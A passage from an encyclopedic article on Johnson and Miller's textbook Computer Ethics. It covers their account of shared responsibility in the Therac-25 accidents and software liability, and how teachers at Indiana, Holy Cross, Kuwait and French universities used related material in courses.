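Johnson and Miller see technology as devices combined with people and social practices. They think that experts who see their work as part of a larger system will pay more attention to the people it affects. This view could also let professionals avoid responsibility, because if every failure has many causes, each person involved can blame someone else. But Johnson and Miller note that experts usually exercise their power by contributing to something larger, so teamwork is no excuse. They don't explain how people should divide the responsibility.

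Loui and Miller have a better answer, because they separate four kinds of responsibility and apply them to the Therac-25:

- Causal responsibility belonged most directly to the operators, who started the treatments. They were not to blame, because they followed standard procedures and the information on their screens was cryptic and misleading.
- Role responsibility comes with an assigned job. The software developers and system engineers had it for the flaws in their designs.
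- Legal responsibility means liability in court, which AECL could have faced.
- Moral responsibility tends to be shared. Each member of a team answers for the team's work as well as for their own, and a hardware engineer who notices a shock hazard must speak up even if safety is someone else's job.

Johnson and Miller say that with the first three kinds of responsibility, if one person is responsible, others tend not to be. This seems wrong for the Therac-25 accidents, where several causes had to combine. But the claim isn't needed for their main point, which is that a person doesn't lose all moral responsibility just because others have some too.

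In 2010, Miller helped write five rules on moral responsibility for computing systems. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, quote the rule that shared responsibility "is not a zero-sum game". A person's responsibility therefore doesn't shrink simply because more people are involved, although people are responsible only for effects they could reasonably foresee. The rules also cover people who knowingly use a system.

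Johnson and Miller also discuss users' responsibility for security breaches. They compare someone with an unprotected computer to a homeowner who leaves the door unlocked. If an intruder gets in, the intruder is at fault. The owner may have been foolish, but security takes time, money and effort, and outsiders rarely know how much of these the owner could spare. The comparison is less helpful for a networked computer, since a hacker can take it over and use it to attack others. Johnson and Miller therefore think that users who have the means bear some responsibility for securing their machines. They suggest that, just as people expect gun owners to use trigger locks, perhaps they should now expect strong passwords on computers connected to the Internet.

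Legal liability depends partly on whether software is a product or a service. Johnson and Miller report that American law had largely come to treat a ready-made package as a product and a custom system as a service. The seller of a product may face strict liability, which can apply even to a manufacturer that did nothing wrong. A service provider's liability depends on whether they were negligent, meaning that they failed to do what a reasonable and prudent person would have done. A security guard who was drunk during a burglary is negligent, but one whom the burglar knocked unconscious is not. A designer may be negligent if their database fails whenever someone merges files, because any competent designer would have known how to avoid that.

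Most software cases are less clear. Tests that were adequate five years ago may be deficient now, and it is hard to say how far behind a software engineer can fall before being incompetent. Experts also don't have to do everything possible. Carmakers know how to build safer cars than they sell, but the safer cars would cost more and use more fuel. Courts usually ask other members of the profession what the standard is, and in computing these witnesses may well disagree, for the same reasons that made licensing difficult. The Therac-25 lawsuits could have shown how a court would judge such a case, but the parties settled all of them.

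## How the book was taught and received

Nobody seems to have published sales figures for the fourth edition or a count of the courses that used it, but a few teachers left course pages online that show in some detail how they taught from it.

### Courses that used the book

In fall 2010 Kalpana Shankar taught Computer and Information Ethics at Indiana University's School of Informatics. Her syllabus lists two textbooks, the fourth edition and Ilana Gershon's *Breakup 2.0*, which she used for classes on social media and online relationships. She told students they needed the fourth edition because of its "substantial changes from the 3rd", and she put the first few chapters online for anyone whose copy came late.

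Shankar's students read the first three chapters in the first three weeks and then the fifth, on software ownership. In October they read five pages on censorship from chapter 6, almost four weeks before she assigned the chapter itself. They returned to the book in December for a class on professional ethics, for which they also read some codes of ethics. Shankar left out chapter 4, on privacy, and instead assigned articles on a medical database in Iceland, an online community of patients, and RFID tags. Projects and papers, including one on Wikipedia and one on video games, made up 45 percent of the grade. The book seems to have given the course its theory and much of its outline, while Shankar found many of the applications elsewhere.

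Constance Royden used the book in two courses at the College of the Holy Cross in Massachusetts. It was the only required textbook for *Ethics of Computing* (2012), which also taught students how computers work, from circuits to networks. In a 2013 course on ethical issues in computer science, Royden paired it with *Readings in CyberEthics*, an anthology edited by Richard Spinello and Herman Tavani. With chapter 6, on order and crime online, Royden assigned news articles about hacktivism and Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered after the book came out.

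Royden's 2013 course materials are the clearest evidence that a teacher took a class through the book's arguments in detail. For one assignment in Royden's *CSCI 328* (2013), students wrote half a page on each of three questions from chapter 7: which issue of professional ethics is central to the Therac-25 case, how the categorical imperative constrains employers, and whether an employee's loyalty has limits. Royden assigned the chapter again in December, this time with readings from the anthology. Royden's *final review* (2013), the review sheet for the final exam, includes negligence, licensing, "guns-for-hire" and the three models of the client relationship.

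Patterson listed *Computer Ethics* as optional reading in a 2017 course for final-year computer science students at Westmont College in California. The course required four other books, including *Obfuscation*, a guide to privacy and protest that Helen Nissenbaum co-wrote. The first chapter of *Computer Ethics* was on the course website, so students could read its argument for the sociotechnical approach without buying the book. The University of Jordan also listed the book as recommended reading and required Sara Baase's *A Gift of Fire*.

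Miller is missing from all the American book lists, which name only Johnson as the author.

These course pages show that the book could serve as a course's only text, and that teachers with other plans could still use parts of it. They cannot show how popular the book was, because many teachers keep their course pages behind a login or delete them when the term ends, and those who leave them up may not be typical.

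### What the book gives a teacher

Pearson sells the book for one-semester courses under several names, from Applied Ethics to Social Effects of Technology. The scenarios are probably the easiest part to use in class, because they leave students with something to argue about. The LambdaMOO case even includes the positions for a debate. After the assault, the users met online to decide what to do with Bungle, the character responsible, and Johnson and Miller describe four camps:

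- Techno-libertarians thought that such attacks were inevitable and that users should protect themselves with software that filtered out the offender's words.
- Legalists objected that nobody could expel Bungle under rules that did not exist, and wanted to create some.
- A third group believed that only the programmers had the power to make rules.
- Anarchists wanted to settle the matter without any social control.

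They reached no agreement, and one of the programmers expelled Bungle anyway.

The second half of the Facebook scenario is fictional. Shawn, who works in human resources, has to look up Ashley, a job applicant who did very well in her interview. He reports that she appears to party often and is drinking in many of her pictures, and the company turns her down. Johnson and Miller ask only, "Is there anything wrong here?" Students first have to decide whose conduct they are judging, because Shawn was following an instruction his unit had agreed on in a meeting he missed.

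The study questions at the end of each chapter are less open. Chapter 1 has eleven, and most require students to define a term or restate an argument, sometimes with an example. Some are worded as if the book is right. Students have to explain "what is wrong with" the standard account and with thinking of technology as material objects, but no question has them consider whether Moor could answer the criticisms. In the best one, students choose a familiar technology and describe its values, which they cannot do by copying from the chapter. Teachers can use these questions to check that students have done the reading, but would have to write others to have them practice the book's dialectic method.

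Students don't have to read the chapters in the printed order, although Shankar's mostly did. Johnson and Miller write that, ideally, only at the end of the book would students ask why computer ethics exists, after some practice with real issues. They put the question first because the answer supplies a framework for everything else. Johnson had suggested that computer science students might read the chapter on professional ethics early, but Shankar and Royden both left it until late in the term.

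A 200-page book also leaves a lot out. Johnson and Miller spend one paragraph on information ethics, a theory they say scholars were debating intensely. According to this theory, all information objects, including people, deserve ethical respect. They refer readers to an article by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and say they will keep to more established theories. Gaps like this may be one reason teachers added articles and anthologies.

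### Published reviews

There is no known published review of the fourth edition. One would most likely have appeared in *Computing Reviews*, *Choice*, *Teaching Philosophy* or *Ethics and Information Technology*. Johnson thanks five academics for reviewing the book before publication, but she does not say what they suggested.

The lack of reviews is weak evidence about the book's quality, since editors may see no reason to review the fourth edition of a well-known textbook. It is still a pity, because the sociotechnical approach was new to the book and would have given a reviewer plenty to discuss. The closest thing to a published response from the classroom, a complaint by an engineer in Kuwait, is not really about that approach.

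### Teaching engineers with diagrams

Sabah Al-Fedaghi taught computer ethics to engineering students at Kuwait University, using the fourth edition as the text. In *Thinging Ethics for Software Engineers*, Al-Fedaghi (2018) reports that explaining ethics in words often gave these students little insight into ethical behavior. They saw ethics as an "alien" subject, a collection of ideas without the system they expected from engineering.

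This criticism applies to textual explanation in general. Al-Fedaghi names the book once, as the course text, and does not point to any passage that failed. Part of what the students disliked is also deliberate, because the book uses a dialectic method rather than a procedure with inputs and outputs.

Al-Fedaghi's remedy is a type of flowchart in which every part is a "machine" that can create, process, release, transfer and receive. One chart represents the version of Kant's categorical imperative under which people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. In the chart, a person thinks of an action, then imagines a world in which that person and at least two others do the same to one another. If the person can accept that world as a moral law, they go ahead with the action.

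A second chart applies this to a famous problem for Kant, in which a murderer asks where his victim is hiding. Al-Fedaghi finds two principles in conflict. If the person lies, the imagined world is one where everyone lies, and if the person tells the truth, it is one where everyone who learns of a hiding place commits murder. The chart makes the steps easy to follow, but the second principle looks like a mistake. Kant's test is for the principle behind a person's own action, and the person answering is not planning to kill anyone. Al-Fedaghi allows for errors of this kind and says that people can correct the charts without affecting the method, but a student could still chart a bad argument without noticing that it is bad.

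Al-Fedaghi also drew a chart of Islamic ethics, because all the students in the class were officially Muslim and might take more interest in their own system. In the chart, a person checks an intended action against the Quran and the example of the Prophet, perhaps with an expert's help, and then freely chooses whether to do it. The action takes place only if God also wills it.

The evidence for the charts is weak. Al-Fedaghi says they raised students' interest, but gives no test results and no comparison with a class that used only text. Al-Fedaghi also admits that nobody has yet analyzed how well the charts can express other theories and dilemmas. The charts might work better for the sociotechnical approach, which Al-Fedaghi did not try to draw, because engineers already diagram where data go and who uses them.

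### Sociotechnical ideas in computing courses today

Johnson and Miller wrote for courses about ethics, but teachers also cover the subject in ordinary computing courses. In *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses*, Smith, Payne and colleagues (2023) surveyed 138 instructors, nearly all in the United States. Each answered for one course, and 76 said that it included ethics. Of these, 55 percent named online resources as the most helpful material, partly because they keep up with the news. Most of the instructors did not want to leave ethics to philosophers or sociologists. However, 68 percent agreed that it takes a substantial amount of teachers' time, and one left ethics out because it was not in the textbook, which the instructor could not change.

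Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have attracted people who already cared about ethics. It also doesn't show that textbooks like *Computer Ethics* have lost readers, because a teacher who needs one exercise for a programming class was unlikely to assign a whole book anyway.

*Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) shows how sociotechnical ideas can fit into a technical class. Bellenguez, Brauner and colleagues describe sessions on navigation apps such as Waze that they have run in France, in various forms, since 2020. In Grenoble, they start by asking students what they would miss most if they had to swap their smartphone for a push-button phone. Finding their way is always among the top three answers.

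The technical part is about Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route. The algorithm relies on the first part of a shortest route always being the shortest way to get that far, which may not be true when there is traffic. For example, a road might take ten minutes for drivers who enter it before minute 2, but only one minute for those who enter it at minute 2. A driver who enters at minute 1 will get to the end at minute 11, while one who takes a slower route to the road and enters at minute 2 will get there at minute 3. The algorithm still works if leaving earlier always means arriving earlier. In symbols, if *c*(*t*) is the travel time for a driver who enters the road at time *t*, then *t*₁ + *c*(*t*₁) must be less than *t*₂ + *c*(*t*₂) whenever *t*₁ is less than *t*₂.

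In the Lyon version of the session, the class next considers where the travel times come from, which leads to the ethics. Apps like Waze get them from their users' phones, so they work well only if many people use them. But when many drivers follow the same advice, they can fill residential streets with traffic that nobody planned for, sometimes past schools. Students list everyone with an interest in the app, including drivers, residents and local authorities, and look for conflicts. They also learn that collecting users' locations is a choice, because a phone can work out its position from satellite signals without sending anything, and cities can measure traffic with sensors in the road.

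Johnson and Miller would recognize this as coshaping. The apps change the traffic, and towns respond with speed bumps and one-way streets, or even reclassify roads to fool the algorithm. In 2022 France passed a law requiring the platforms to offer greener routes. Bellenguez and colleagues share the book's view that no tool is neutral, but they do not cite the book. They trace the idea of "socio-technical" systems to the Tavistock Institute in London, where researchers were writing about it by 1959. Their course parallels the book, but there is no reason to think it was derived from it.

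They think students get more involved when the ethics comes up in the same session as the algorithm, because students can then see the link with their future jobs. Like Al-Fedaghi, they rely on their own classroom experience and do not compare their sessions with a separate ethics course. Their students do say they like the combination, and often leave frustrated that they did not have time to say everything.

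The French sessions also discuss how much responsibility falls on someone who builds only part of a system, a question Johnson and Miller left vague. Bellenguez and colleagues tell students that designers are responsible for the values they put into a tool, but not for everything that happens when other people later use it in situations the designers never saw. Some decisions, such as what a city's streets are for, belong to the public. The group thinks experts can help with these decisions by explaining the technical choices and risks to everyone else.
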